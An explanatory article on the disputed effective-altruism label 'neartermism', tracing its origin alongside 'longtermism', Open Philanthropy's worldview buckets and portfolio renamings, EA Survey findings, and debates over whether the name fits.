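# Neartermism: the disputed name for effective altruist causes that are not longtermist

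## What does "neartermism" mean, and whom does it describe?

Neartermism is a label from effective altruism for work that mainly benefits people and animals living now or soon. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare broad problems, which they call cause areas, and debate where additional money and workers should go. In EA usage, neartermist causes normally include malaria in poor countries and the conditions of hens on factory farms, while longtermist causes include engineered pandemics and the dangers of advanced AI.

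"Neartermism" arose as the opposite of "longtermism", so its meaning depends on the definition of longtermism, which has changed more than once.

### Longtermism, the word it answers

Before 2017, effective altruists who cared most about the distant future had no name for their outlook. They usually spoke of people interested in reducing existential risk, meaning dangers that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. In October 2017 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed "longtermism" and defined it strictly, as the view that what matters most about an action today is its effect on the very long-run future.

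By 2019 he thought this claim was too strong to be called simply "longtermism". He guessed that most people would accept the long-run future as one important priority but would balk at the idea that it outranks everything else. He noted that environmentalists do not hold that protecting the environment is always the most important thing. So he renamed the 2017 claim "strong longtermism" and gave "longtermism" a minimal definition. Under this definition, people who live in the future matter just as much as people alive today, society currently favours people alive today, and we should correct that and help the long-run future go well.

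His co-author Hilary Greaves suggested an even weaker definition, that an outcome has the same intrinsic value no matter when it happens. MacAskill found that too broad, because someone could agree with it, decide that nobody can predictably improve the world a thousand years from now, and give everything to malaria charities. In November 2021 he settled on the wording for his book *What We Owe the Future*, which defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, and strong longtermism as the view that it is *the* key priority. Press accounts sometimes blur this history. Steele (2022), in *'Longtermism'*, gives the milder wording as the 2017 definition, which makes the original proposal look more modest than it was.

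If "neartermist" simply means "not longtermist", who counts as one depends on how longtermism is defined. A donor who splits her money between bed nets and pandemic prevention, and thinks both matter a great deal, would be a neartermist under MacAskill's first definition of longtermism but probably not under his 2021 definition, even if her views stayed the same.

### From "short-termism" to "neartermism"

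EAs could draw the contrast without an -ism. An undated essay on the website Reducing Suffering contrasts altruists who focus on "the short term" with those who focus on the far future. The blog post *The Hidden Cost of Shifting Away from Poverty* (2017), from the same month as MacAskill's proposal, describes EA organisations moving from "poverty" to "the far future".

In 2019, MacAskill assumed that the opposite of his term "longtermism" would be "shorttermism", though he admitted that the double "t" looked strange and was not sure how often anyone would use the word. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with EA (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), had already used a rival term in print.

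The earliest use of "near-termist" that can be dated with confidence seems to be from January 2018, in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky 2018). In this post Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, set a "long-termist" worldview beside two "near-termist" ones, one that gives animals significant weight and one that leaves them out. He had promised a post on the subject on 4 December 2017, at an event in San Francisco held by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He explained there that the best use of money depends on how much one cares about chickens and how one counts future generations. In the transcript, *SF research event 2017-12-4 Open Phil half* (GiveWell 2018), he talks about worldviews and philosophical positions but never says "near-termist". Karnofsky credits nobody with the word, and it is not known who coined it.

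In *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, a 2021 podcast interview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Berger, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, recalled that he and his colleagues had fallen into "neartermism" more or less by accident, "just by contrast to longtermism". Before that they had said "short-termism", which he called "even more of a slur". The word is already a criticism in business, where critics accuse managers of short-termism for chasing this quarter's profits. Berger gave no dates. If he has the order right, his colleagues had started to drop "short-termism" by January 2018, about three months after MacAskill proposed "longtermism".

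*Global health and wellbeing*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists "short-termism", "neartermism" and "non-longtermism" as names for the same approach. The entry's title is the name that Open Philanthropy adopted in 2021.

People have never agreed on whether "neartermism" describes a particular belief or only a lack of belief in longtermism. Introducing Berger, the interviewer Rob Wiblin described people who want to improve the world today in concrete, observable ways, even if that means working on smaller problems. By that description, being able to see whether the work succeeds matters about as much as when the benefit comes. A year later, in *Can we agree on a better name than 'near-termist'?*, david_reinstein (2022) reported that EAs often use the word more loosely, for anyone who does not fully accept all of longtermism's tenets or conclusions.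 That use covers many people, including some who have never thought about time.

### Which causes it covers

Global health and poverty are central to every version. Karnofsky's example in 2017 was parasitic infections, which affect more than half of all children in some regions of Africa and can be treated with pills for about fifty cents a year. Farm animal welfare usually comes next. His example there was campaigns pressing food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. By then, groups with Open Philanthropy funding had won hundreds of corporate pledges, which he thought could benefit about 300 million hens at any given time.

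The list of neartermist causes often also includes scientific research and policy advocacy, as in the EA Forum entry. Berger also classed Open Philanthropy's work on criminal justice reform in the United States as neartermist. Science funding is hard to classify, though. Karnofsky described one project, a drug that would work against many different viruses. It might help ordinary patients, and governments could also stockpile it in case of the worst pandemic in history.

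Pandemic preparedness is similarly hard to classify. In 2018, Open Philanthropy gave it as an example of what a long-termist share of its money might fund, and EA surveys have classified it the same way. But a bad pandemic kills people who are alive when it starts, so people can worry about one without having a view about the distant future. Karnofsky opened his own case for pandemic preparedness with the pandemic that followed the First World War and killed more people than the war had.

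Climate change is hard to classify as neartermist or longtermist. Karnofsky named it alongside nuclear war as something that could knock civilisation off course for many generations, which is a longtermist reason to care about it. But EAs who rate it highly also tend to rate global poverty highly.

### Who the neartermists are, according to the EA Survey

That last observation comes from the EA Survey, run by the research group Rethink Priorities. The survey offers the best evidence on whom the label describes. Respondents rate each cause from 1 (it should get no resources) to 5 (it should be the top priority). To see whether the ratings fall into groups, the researchers have used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying attitudes, or "factors", that could account for most of the correlations between ratings. For example, if people who give AI risk a high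 score also tend to give nuclear war a high score, a single factor might account for both. The analysis gives each cause a "loading" on each factor, which measures how closely the ratings of that cause follow the factor.

In the 2020 data, factor analysis produced three clusters: longtermist causes, neartermist causes, and "meta" work such as building the EA movement. Animal welfare loaded only very weakly on its factor. The names of the clusters are interpretations, since a factor analysis can show that the same people like global poverty and mental health work, but not whether they like them because the benefits arrive soon.

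Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, sorted the causes in the 2022 survey, which had about 3,000 respondents, using those earlier analyses and their own theoretical judgement. They counted AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear risk, other existential risks and "other longtermist" as longtermist, and mental health, global poverty and "neartermist other" as neartermist. They put animal welfare in neither group. They also left out climate change because some people might support it for the sake of the far future, even though its ratings went with those of the neartermist causes.

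They then looked at where each person's highest rating went:

| Highest rating went to | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A longtermist cause, no neartermist one | 38% |
| A neartermist cause, no longtermist one | 21% |
| Both | 26% |
| Neither | 16% |

(The total is 101% because of rounding.) About a fifth of respondents were neartermists in the exclusive sense, and a larger group put at least one cause from each side at the top.

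Respondents could give a top rating to five longtermist causes but only three neartermist ones, which probably tilts the count a little toward longtermism. The 16% does not include every animal advocate, because anyone who gave both animal welfare and AI risk a 5 was counted as longtermist. The survey also reaches a larger proportion of highly engaged EAs than of casual ones. Among respondents who described their engagement as considerable or high, 47% favoured only a longtermist cause and 13% only a neartermist one. Among the rest, the figures were 26% and 31%. The share of neartermists in the wider movement is therefore probably above 21%.

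It is not clear why engagement matters this much. People may become longtermists as they get more involved; in 2019, 57% of respondents who had switched causes had switched away from global poverty. Or people who care about poverty may gradually leave as the movement turns to other causes. One reader suggested that the measure of engagement is flawed because it favours people who work at EA organisations over those who quietly donate. Moss granted that engagement is not the same as commitment, but replied that respondents who had signed the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income, also leaned longtermist. With other traits held constant, older respondents leaned more toward neartermist causes, while men, and to a slight degree white respondents, leaned more toward longtermist ones.

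The 2022 survey also asked whether effects on the very distant future should count for more than anything else when one is trying to do good. Of the respondents, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed, with relatively few in the middle. The statement is close to MacAskill's strong version of longtermism, so a person could disagree with it and still be a longtermist by his 2021 definition. Elsey and Moss also scored each respondent by subtracting their average rating of global poverty and mental health from their average rating of the main longtermist causes. This score had a correlation of 0.457 with agreement. That is respectable for survey data of this kind, but the stated belief still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in which side people favour. Many of the people whom the survey counts as neartermist by their causes must therefore favour those causes for reasons other than disagreeing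 with the statement.

A smaller follow-up survey in December 2023 and January 2024 asked about 600 respondents how they would divide EA's resources. On average, they gave 29.7% to global health and development, 23.8% to farmed and wild animals together, 39.2% to AI and other existential risks, and the rest to other causes.

For the 2024 survey, Rethink Priorities dropped the longtermist and neartermist scores and asked roughly 1,850 people a similar question with broader categories, including a separate one for near-term work on animals. The averages were about 37% for near-term work on humans, 35% for longtermist work and 24% for near-term work on animals. The results also give 10% for other causes, which brings the total to 106%, so there is an error somewhere. The first two figures fit the separate averages for more and less engaged respondents. Those averages leave at most about 31% for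 animals and other causes combined, but the published figures for the two add up to 34%. The 10% is more likely to be wrong than the 24%, which is close to the follow-up's figure for animals, but this is a guess.

Whichever figure is wrong, including animal causes changes the near-term share more than the error does. Near-term causes get between 55% and 61% of the resources if animal causes are included, but 37%, roughly level with longtermism, if only human causes are counted.

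## How did Open Philanthropy use the label to divide its money, and why did it drop it?

Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. At the start of 2018 Open Philanthropy expected its giving to grow a great deal, and Karnofsky wanted a way to decide how much each cause should get before the budgets went up. In the post Open Philanthropy published that January, he used "near-termist" as a budgeting term with a fairly exact meaning.

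### The three worldviews of 2018

Karnofsky started from "worldviews", his name for sets of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. A worldview can combine moral values, beliefs about facts and habits of reasoning. He thought two disagreements mattered most for the budget.

One disagreement was about animals' moral weight, meaning how much their wellbeing counts compared with a human's. An "animal-inclusive" view gives most of the fish, birds and mammals that donors could help at least 1% of a human's moral weight. A "human-centric" view in effect gives them none. The other disagreement was about the future. Long-termists judge a grant by how much it improves the odds of a good long-run outcome for civilisation, while near-termists judge it over a shorter period. That makes four combinations, but Karnofsky thought long-termists would fund much the same work whichever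 view of animals they held. He therefore merged the two long-termist combinations, leaving three worldviews: long-termist, near-termist and human-centric, and near-termist and animal-inclusive.

He suggested two possible tests for a near-termist grant. One counts the good done per dollar that somebody could, in principle, observe within about 50 years. The other counts benefits to future generations but caps them at roughly 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today.

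Both tests include more of the future than the word "neartermism" suggests. Fifty years covers most of the life of a child who sleeps under a bed net today. The second test has no time limit, and with roughly eight billion people alive, its cap would allow for somewhere between 80 billion and 800 billion future people. The cap excludes only the astronomically large populations that allow the far future to outweigh everything else.

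The tests do not sort causes neatly either. Karnofsky pointed out that work on global catastrophic risks, which could kill or seriously harm people worldwide, might be worth funding for the sake of the current generation alone.

He gave two reasons for taking the near-termist view seriously. The first was doubt about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with the value of creating new people. His intuition was that improving the lives of people who will exist anyway matters far more than making it likelier that many happy people will exist. This leans toward a person-affecting view, on which creating happy people adds no value. But he put the chance well above 10% that he would eventually change his mind and decide, for example, that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today would imply.

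The second ground was distrust of speculation. Karnofsky found it reasonable to be suspicious of radical conclusions that rest on guesses about the distant future, even if one discounts the guesses for being unlikely. Many people believe such guesses have a poor track record, though Open Philanthropy was still investigating whether it is as bad as they think. Someone could accept both grounds and still think that a person born in 2300 matters as much as one alive now.

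### Why he wanted separate buckets

Karnofsky used chickens to show a problem with the obvious way to divide a budget, which is to convert every grant into a common unit, such as lives improved per dollar, and fund the best ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it counts for nothing. On average, a chicken then counts 0.5% as much as a human. A grant that helps 1,000 humans is therefore worse than one that helps 300,000 chickens, which is equivalent to helping 1,500 humans, but better than one that helps 100,000 chickens, which is equivalent to helping 500.

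The comparison becomes lopsided once costs are included. In a second, hypothetical example, a dollar spent on campaigns against cages improves 1,000 years of chicken life, while GiveWell's top charities need $500 to improve one year of human life by an equivalent amount. If chickens are weighted at 0.5% of humans, the dollar for chickens does as much good as improving five years of human life, which is 2,500 times what the dollar for humans does. So a donor who thinks there is a 50% chance that chickens matter at all would still give everything to chickens while such opportunities lasted. Long-termism can outweigh both near-termist views in the same way, because there could be so many future people.

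One of Karnofsky's objections to letting this calculation decide was that the answer depends on the choice of unit. If we fix a human's value at 1, a chicken's value averages 0.5% of that across the two views. If we instead fix a chicken's value at 1, a human is worth 100 on the animal-inclusive view and an astronomical number on the human-centric view, so the average is also astronomical and all the money goes to humans. The same beliefs therefore lead to opposite advice. He found the first method more intuitive, but he knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

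He also thought the method assumed its own conclusion. If people are near-termists because they distrust calculations dominated by speculative numbers, such a calculation can't fairly settle whether they are right.

His other objections were more practical. If Open Philanthropy spent everything on long-termist causes, it would rarely find out whether its work was succeeding, and if it spent everything on animals, it would have less influence on other philanthropists. Using a common unit could also lead it to pass up extraordinary opportunities. He imagined a chance to improve two million years of human life for $1 million, perhaps by funding a treatment for a rare disease. At two years per dollar, this would be about 1,000 times better than the usual human-centric grant, but it would still rank below helping chickens, at five years per dollar. Karnofsky saw a strong intuitive case for funding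 it anyway.

His alternative was to divide the money into "buckets", each with its own standard, so that a grant competes only with others in the same bucket. This was a way to practise worldview diversification, Open Philanthropy's term for putting substantial money behind each of several worldviews it finds plausible. The simplest version would give every bucket the same amount, which he called "blunt and unprincipled". He wanted to adjust the amounts for how plausible each worldview seemed and how much was at stake if it was right. He also wanted to allow for bargains that people with different worldviews might have struck. For example, near-termists might agree to give up some money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century turned out to be very high, in exchange for extra money if it turned out to be low.

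### The planned shares and the actual ones

Karnofsky expected to recommend at least 50% of all available capital for long-termist buckets and about 10% for "straightforward charity", which meant helping people in need using plain reasoning and no exotic claims. In practice, this 10% would follow GiveWell's recommendations. He also wanted at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research, and a substantial but unspecified amount for farm animals, and he left the rest open.

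The 10% was separate from the human-centric near-termist bucket. Karnofsky thought near-termist reasoning could itself lead to very unconventional grants, so he wanted to set this money aside in case it did. He admitted he had no fully satisfying argument for this. Part of his reason was that a version of himself who had never thought about AI risk would distrust a funder that gave nothing to plainly good charities.

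Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan gave the larger share of its money to longtermist causes, but for years most of its spending went to other causes. In May 2023, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) reported that roughly 70% of all funding through 2022 had gone to the portfolio once called near-termist and 30% to longtermist areas. Berger explained that longtermist spending had mostly depended on how many good grants staff could find. The split was still consistent with the 2018 plan, because the planned shares applied to all the money Open Philanthropy would eventually give away, and Karnofsky thought peak giving could be ten or more years off.

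### The dispute inside the near-termist share

The buckets determined how neartermist causes would compete with longtermist ones, but people still disagreed about how to divide the neartermist money between humans and animals. In 2023 Ariel Simnegar argued on the EA Forum that animals should get most of it. By Simnegar's count, animal welfare had received an average of 17% of Open Philanthropy's neartermist funding each year.

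Simnegar's argument relied on research into moral weights by Rethink Priorities, which Open Philanthropy had helped fund with a $315,500 grant in 2021. Simnegar combined those weights with estimates of what cage-free campaigns achieve and concluded that the campaigns had done about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities. Even if the next campaign were only a tenth as effective as the average one, it would still do about 100 times as much good per dollar as those charities. Simnegar argued that rejecting this conclusion would require an extreme belief, such as that pleasure and pain make up only 0.1% of what matters in a human life, or that a unit of human welfare counts 1,000 times as much as the same unit in another animal. Simnegar asked for the share of funding that went to animal welfare to grow over several years until it approached a majority.

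Emily Oehlsen, who led the grantmaking on that side of Open Philanthropy, replied that its own estimate of the gap between the next animal grant and the next human one was at most about tenfold, not 1,000-fold. She considered a tenfold gap within the margin of error because the inputs were so uncertain. She understood the 1,000-fold figure to imply that moving one hen to better conditions for about ten months was worth a year of human life. She said that her disagreement with Simnegar came from several hard-to-estimate quantities, not only from moral weights, but she did not publish Open Philanthropy's numbers.

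Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from comparing average past campaigns with the next available grant. Simnegar's own adjustment for this reduces the 1,000 to 100. Outsiders can't check the rest of the gap without Open Philanthropy's figures. The 2018 problem about units came up again in the comments, where a critic of the Rethink Priorities research argued that fixing the value of a human and letting the value of small animals vary had largely determined the result in advance. A member of the research team replied that they had considered the problem and still thought the method worth developing.

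But even a reliable tenfold advantage would be enough to move most of the money if animals and humans were competing for a single near-termist budget. Oehlsen said that Open Philanthropy had so far used separate standards for the two, much as Karnofsky had proposed, and had not decided whether to try to equalise the returns. Simnegar treated "neartermism" as one budget with one goal, which is a natural reading of the word, but the 2018 post had described two near-termist worldviews so that they would not have to be judged by the same measure.

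The philosopher Richard Chappell made a more basic complaint in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking* (2024), arguing that Open Philanthropy's worldviews poorly justified its actual grants. The human-only near-termist bucket worried him most. If people support global health because they want to stay close to common sense, he argued, then "neartermism" is the wrong label for their view, because a consistent neartermist might have to prioritize huge numbers of shrimp over poor people. He proposed three different buckets: pure suffering reduction, reliable growth in humanity's capacities, and long shots with a very large potential impact. Global health would belong in the second, because healthy people do useful things for others.

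Rohin Shah, replying in the comments, doubted that global health work would look anything like it does now under this approach. He argued that a funder who really wanted to build capacity might choose beneficiaries by how much they could later contribute, and stop helping people in extreme poverty. Chappell answered that the cost of helping people varies much more than their ability to contribute, so poor countries would still offer the best value. Another commenter objected that most people who fund global health simply value saving human lives and see any later benefits as a bonus. That seems to describe donors accurately, and it counts against Chappell's replacement. His criticism of the label holds up better, because when Karnofsky defended the human-centric view in 2018, he appealed to special obligations to humans and to distrust of numerical estimates of moral weight, neither of which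 concerns time.

### Global Health and Wellbeing replaces "near-termist"

By the time of these arguments, Open Philanthropy had already dropped the word. In mid-2021 it promoted Berger to co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky and put him in charge of global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and criminal justice reform, among other causes. In the announcement, Open Philanthropy renamed this portfolio "Global Health and Wellbeing" and gave two reasons. The new name pointed to the outcomes that the work was trying to produce, and "near-termism" gave the false impression that the work did not value future generations. (Berger made a fuller case against the word elsewhere.)

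Karnofsky, who wrote the announcement, then listed three differences between Berger's team and the longtermist team. Berger's team gave more weight to evidence, precedent and track record, although it also funded some long shots in policy and science. It expected its work to have recognisable results within about ten years, whereas some key premises of the longtermist work might not become clear for decades. It judged grants by how much they increased health or wellbeing worldwide, while the longtermist team judged them by how much they raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future.

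The second difference involves time. In 2018 the 50-year limit was a possible rule for which benefits to count, whereas the ten years in the 2021 list describe how soon staff can expect to learn whether a grant worked. The list does not require Berger's team to ignore benefits that arrive later.

The new name, Global Health and Wellbeing, fits animals less well because "global health" usually refers to humans. The portfolio officially included both human-centred and farm animal work, but when Oehlsen answered Simnegar, she used its initials only for the human-centred work and a separate abbreviation for farm animals.

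### The longtermist portfolio loses its name too

For two years, Open Philanthropy had one portfolio named after its goals and another, "Longtermism", named after a philosophy. In 2023 it renamed "Longtermism" as "Global Catastrophic Risks", which ended the mismatch. The change must have come between 10 May, when Berger's annual review still used the old name, and 26 September, when Open Philanthropy announced new roles on its "Global Catastrophic Risks Team".

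Berger (2024) explained in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that AI and engineered pandemics were not only long-term risks, since both could threaten many people's lives in the near future. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* gives the same reason and adds that the new name better parallels "Global Health and Wellbeing".

The standard for judging grants changed along with the name. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios*, the team now asked how much a grant reduces the chance of a catastrophe that endangers billions of people. Someone with no interest in the distant future could use the same standard. After the renaming, neither portfolio's name referred to when people live.

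Open Philanthropy still divided its budget between the two portfolios. From the end of 2022, staff reviewed the split, partly because of the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of work on catastrophic risks. That field was now likely to receive far less money, so each additional dollar could be expected to achieve more there. Berger reported in March 2024 that Open Philanthropy had decided to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants, and to cut its donations to GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year.

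### What remains of the split in 2026

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 for reasons that had little to do with this history. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says the main reason was that the organisation was increasingly working with donors other than Good Ventures, and mentions that people often confused it with better-known organisations. But the reorganisation that came with the name did affect the buckets, because it turned the former programme areas into funds that outside donors can support one at a time (Coefficient Giving 2025). A donor who cares only about lead poisoning or AI safety can now give to that fund without taking a position on near-termism.

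Donors who want advice on the whole range of worldviews, above all Good Ventures, still have to decide how to divide money between them. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews: Global Health and Wellbeing, Global Catastrophic Risk, Scientific and Technological Progress, and Animal-Inclusive. The list no longer includes "near-termist", and animals and science each have their own worldview. The reasoning is still close to Karnofsky's. Coefficient Giving doubts that any common scale can compare the worldviews, and accepts that it will not maximise impact by any single standard.

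The organisation still manages its work through the two large portfolios. In November 2025, *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025) described a leadership team that oversees the whole catastrophic-risk portfolio, with well over $500 million in grants expected that year. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed a little over $1 billion in 2025, so catastrophic risks probably received about half, the share that Karnofsky had planned in 2018 for long-termist work.

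The balance then seems to have shifted back. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that year's increase from $175 million to $1 billion. Before the increase, GiveWell had reported that its recommendations would probably make up a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's 2026 spending, almost exactly the old figure for straightforward charity. If the rest of the budget stayed as planned, the increase would bring the share to around 40%. Coefficient Giving called the increase a one-off surge and justified it mainly by the growing amounts it expects Good Ventures and other funders to give in the coming years.

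The same announcement shows that Global Health and Wellbeing still has its own bar, the minimum good that a dollar must do. Coefficient Giving halved it, so a health grant now qualifies if it buys a year of healthy life for up to $100, compared with about $50 before. Farm animal welfare had a separate bar as of 2025, and Coefficient Giving relies more on qualitative comparison for grants against catastrophic risks. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving still used the 2021 name for the portfolio in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) and invited proposals for new funds within it.

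## Is the label accurate, and what would be a better name?

Open Philanthropy could drop "near-termist" by renaming a portfolio, but effective altruists still needed a name for people in the movement who favor causes that are not longtermist. Many effective altruists dislike "neartermist" because they think it misdescribes what those people believe, though some of their objections are stronger than others.

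### Time discounting

"Neartermist" sounds like a name for someone who thinks it is better in itself to help people sooner. That would be time discounting, which means counting a benefit for less merely because it comes later. Even at a modest rate of 3% a year, saving a life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as saving one today.

In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin said "neartermism" would be a reasonable name for that view, or for the view that people alive now matter more than future generations. Berger replied that the first view has few defenders and that he wouldn't want to endorse it himself, though it might have some appeal to ordinary people. He worried that the word made his team's work seem to depend on a theory of discounting or of population ethics, which was "very much not how we think about it".

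Berger seems to be right about discounting. When David Reinstein asked the EA Forum for a better name in 2022, one reader guessed that all neartermists had a high discount rate. Another, JackM, answered that such rates are "virtually unheard of" among EAs. Neither Berger nor JackM had survey data, but nobody in the discussion defended discounting for its own sake. If an EA Forum reader can misunderstand the word this way, outsiders probably will too.

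Berger is less convincing about population ethics. Karnofsky gave it as his first reason for taking the near-termist view seriously, and Reinstein thought it was one of the main reasons people doubt longtermism. Reinstein's list of reasons for helping people and animals today starts with rejecting total utilitarianism, which adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live and so counts creating happy people as good. Someone with a person-affecting view might calculate that the best way to help those who are sure to exist is to help them now. Other people are unsure which theory is right. Some feel a special obligation to their contemporaries. Others doubt that anyone can reliably help people in the far future, or even prevent extinction, although Reinstein himself thought it fairly obvious that some actions reduce extinction risk.

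Of these reasons, only the obligation to contemporaries closely resembles what "neartermist" suggests, and even that is more about who benefits than when. Doubt about influencing the far future is a belief about facts, and someone who has it could switch causes if somebody found a dependable way to help people in the year 3000.

Reinstein's solution was to say "not longtermist". He thought it was bad practice to describe everyone outside a movement by reversing the positive part of its name. For example, people who favour abortion rights are not "anti-life", and someone unpersuaded by the men's rights movement does not necessarily think men have no rights.

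JackM, who considers himself a longtermist, objected that "not longtermist" makes longtermism sound like the default position in EA. Michael Dickens had the opposite intuition, since people usually name the unusual position, which is why there is a word for effective altruists but none for everyone else. Denise Melchin saw no problem with "neartermist" and suspected that it only sounds negative because longtermism is so dominant in EA. She may be right about the word's tone, but it still misled the reader who took it to mean a high discount rate.

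### When the "long-term" danger comes first

Peter Wildeford, commenting on Reinstein's post, raised a different problem, that "neartermists" sometimes wait longer for results than longtermists do. Some longtermists who work on AI risk think there is a real chance that everyone will die within 15 years, while "neartermists" fund deworming pills and charter cities (new cities with their own rules), which may take 20 to 50 years to pay off.

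Reinstein replied that the difference is why extinction matters. He thought longtermists worry about it because it would prevent perhaps a trillion happy beings from ever living, not because it would be bad for people alive today. Fifty years is a long time in ordinary speech but not by longtermist standards. Wildeford agreed that the labels depend more on what is at stake, and for how long, than on how soon an action takes effect.

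Neel Nanda, who works on AI risk, objected that he cares a lot about harm to people alive today. He thought their interests alone justified the work, given beliefs about AI common in his field. If he is right, people who work on AI risk may or may not be longtermists, depending on their reasons for doing it.

In *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (Slow Boring, 2022), the journalist Matthew Yglesias argued that people who warn about AI are making a contentious factual claim, that current research could well lead to human extinction within 20 to 40 years. He said it takes no unusual philosophy to conclude that we should try to prevent that. He compared their position to that of a bed net researcher who discovers a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within our lifetimes. The researcher would have to convince people that the parasite was real, but wouldn't have to change their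 worldview.

Time still matters when comparing a catastrophe that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, an example Yglesias takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the second is about 1% worse, because it adds 80 million deaths to 7.92 billion. If future people also count, and the survivors of the first catastrophe would rebuild, the second could be vastly worse. So longtermists and neartermists can agree that both catastrophes would be terrible and still disagree about how much more to spend on preventing the second.

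### Are present lives enough?

A hypothetical example illustrates Nanda's claim. If $100 million reduced the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, at $12,500 each.

That is more than twice what it costs to save a life with malaria nets. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the nets that GiveWell funded through the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 cost an average of $5,500 per life saved. GiveWell (2024) put the typical range for its top charities at $3,000 to $5,500 per life. As a rough check, GiveWell expects the $427 million it directed in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. The cost must be a little lower for the grants meant mainly to save lives, because the $427 million also includes grants with other aims.

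But the $12,500 depends entirely on the assumed reduction in risk:

| Assumed cut in extinction risk from $100 million | Present lives saved, in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $125,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| About 2.3 in a million | About 18,000 | About $5,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $1,250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $125 |

The break-even point is about 2.3 in a million. Nobody can measure a change that small in the probability of extinction, so whether someone thinks the money is well spent will mostly depend on their prior beliefs about the danger and how much can be done about it.

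In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), Eli Lifland made more detailed estimates to test claims like Nanda's. For AI, he assumed that spending $100 million a year for 30 years would reduce the risk by 1% of its current level, which he took to be 10%, following the philosopher Toby Ord. The total of $3 billion would then cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, saving 8 million present lives at a cost of $375 each. This was a twelfth of the $4,500 per life he used for GiveWell's charities, but close to his $450 for animal welfare work, which he converted into human lives using very uncertain moral weights.

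Lifland's figure for engineered pandemics shows how much such estimates depend on assumptions. A published estimate implied a cost of about $104,000 per life, but Lifland used $1,000, partly because the published estimate was meant to be conservative and partly because the same work would also prevent smaller pandemics. Because the estimates were so uncertain, he treated tenfold or even hundredfold differences as rough ties, and concluded that strongly favouring extinction risks probably does require caring about future people.

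Commenters gave reasons why even his estimates might be too favourable to work on extinction. One pointed out that many people alive now will die of other causes before a catastrophe later this century, so it would kill fewer of them than he assumed. Another expected donors to spend at least tens of billions of dollars on these risks over the next few decades, and thought each additional dollar would achieve 10 to 100 times less than each of the first billion did. That would raise Lifland's AI figure to between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, which is anywhere from slightly better than malaria nets to much worse. Lifland found this plausible but not obvious, because AI safety was so young that it might not have had any easy wins to use up.

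Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, also guessed that reducing catastrophic risks is probably not the most cost-effective way to help those alive today. He expected work on farm animals to do more good than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, which he considered hard to influence, but he said he had not done the calculations. Ian David Moss was among those who disagreed. His organisation, the Effective Institutions Project, had made rough estimates in which preventing global catastrophes was hard to beat even when only the next ten years counted, though the estimates left out animals. Moss argued that GiveWell looks for the best causes among those with highly developed evidence, and that many other causes look competitive with bed nets once donors stop requiring that kind of certainty.

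Moss's reply points to a difference unrelated to time. Two donors could both care only about people alive today, yet one might buy nets while the other funds AI safety because she is willing to act on a rough guess. Barnes noted that if reducing catastrophic risks helps the current generation more per dollar, it is unclear why EAs would donate to global health at all.

Yglesias gave a partial answer in his response to Lifland, arguing that choosing a top priority is often "a little bit fake" because most people quickly run out of useful things to do about AI. He takes the danger seriously but thinks writing about it every week would not help anyone, whereas he can always give more to GiveWell, which receives 10% of his newsletter's subscription revenue. Nobody could infer his views on AI or the distant future from his donations.

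### "Not-black cats"

In a comment on Reinstein's post, Stephen Clare doubted that the group needed a name and compared looking for one to looking for a word for all cats that aren't black. Longtermism is only one of many ways in which EA causes differ. Others include whether they help people or animals and how certain the results are. He saw no simple label that could cover animal welfare, poverty, mental health, research on how science works and campaigns for more housing, and he preferred to talk about each cause separately.

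Michael Townsend agreed that neartermism was not a natural category but thought people used the word because it was helpful. EAs often want to distinguish longtermism from the other views in their movement, and Open Philanthropy had organised itself roughly around that distinction. Another commenter pointed out that "atheist" is useful even though it only describes what someone doesn't believe.

This is a good argument for having some word, but not for choosing "neartermist" over the alternatives. Townsend preferred "not longtermist" because it seems to describe people outside a particular set of ideas, whereas "neartermist" sounds like a view somebody might hold. Reinstein, too, agreed with Clare that the category was unnatural, and only wanted people to stop calling it "neartermism".

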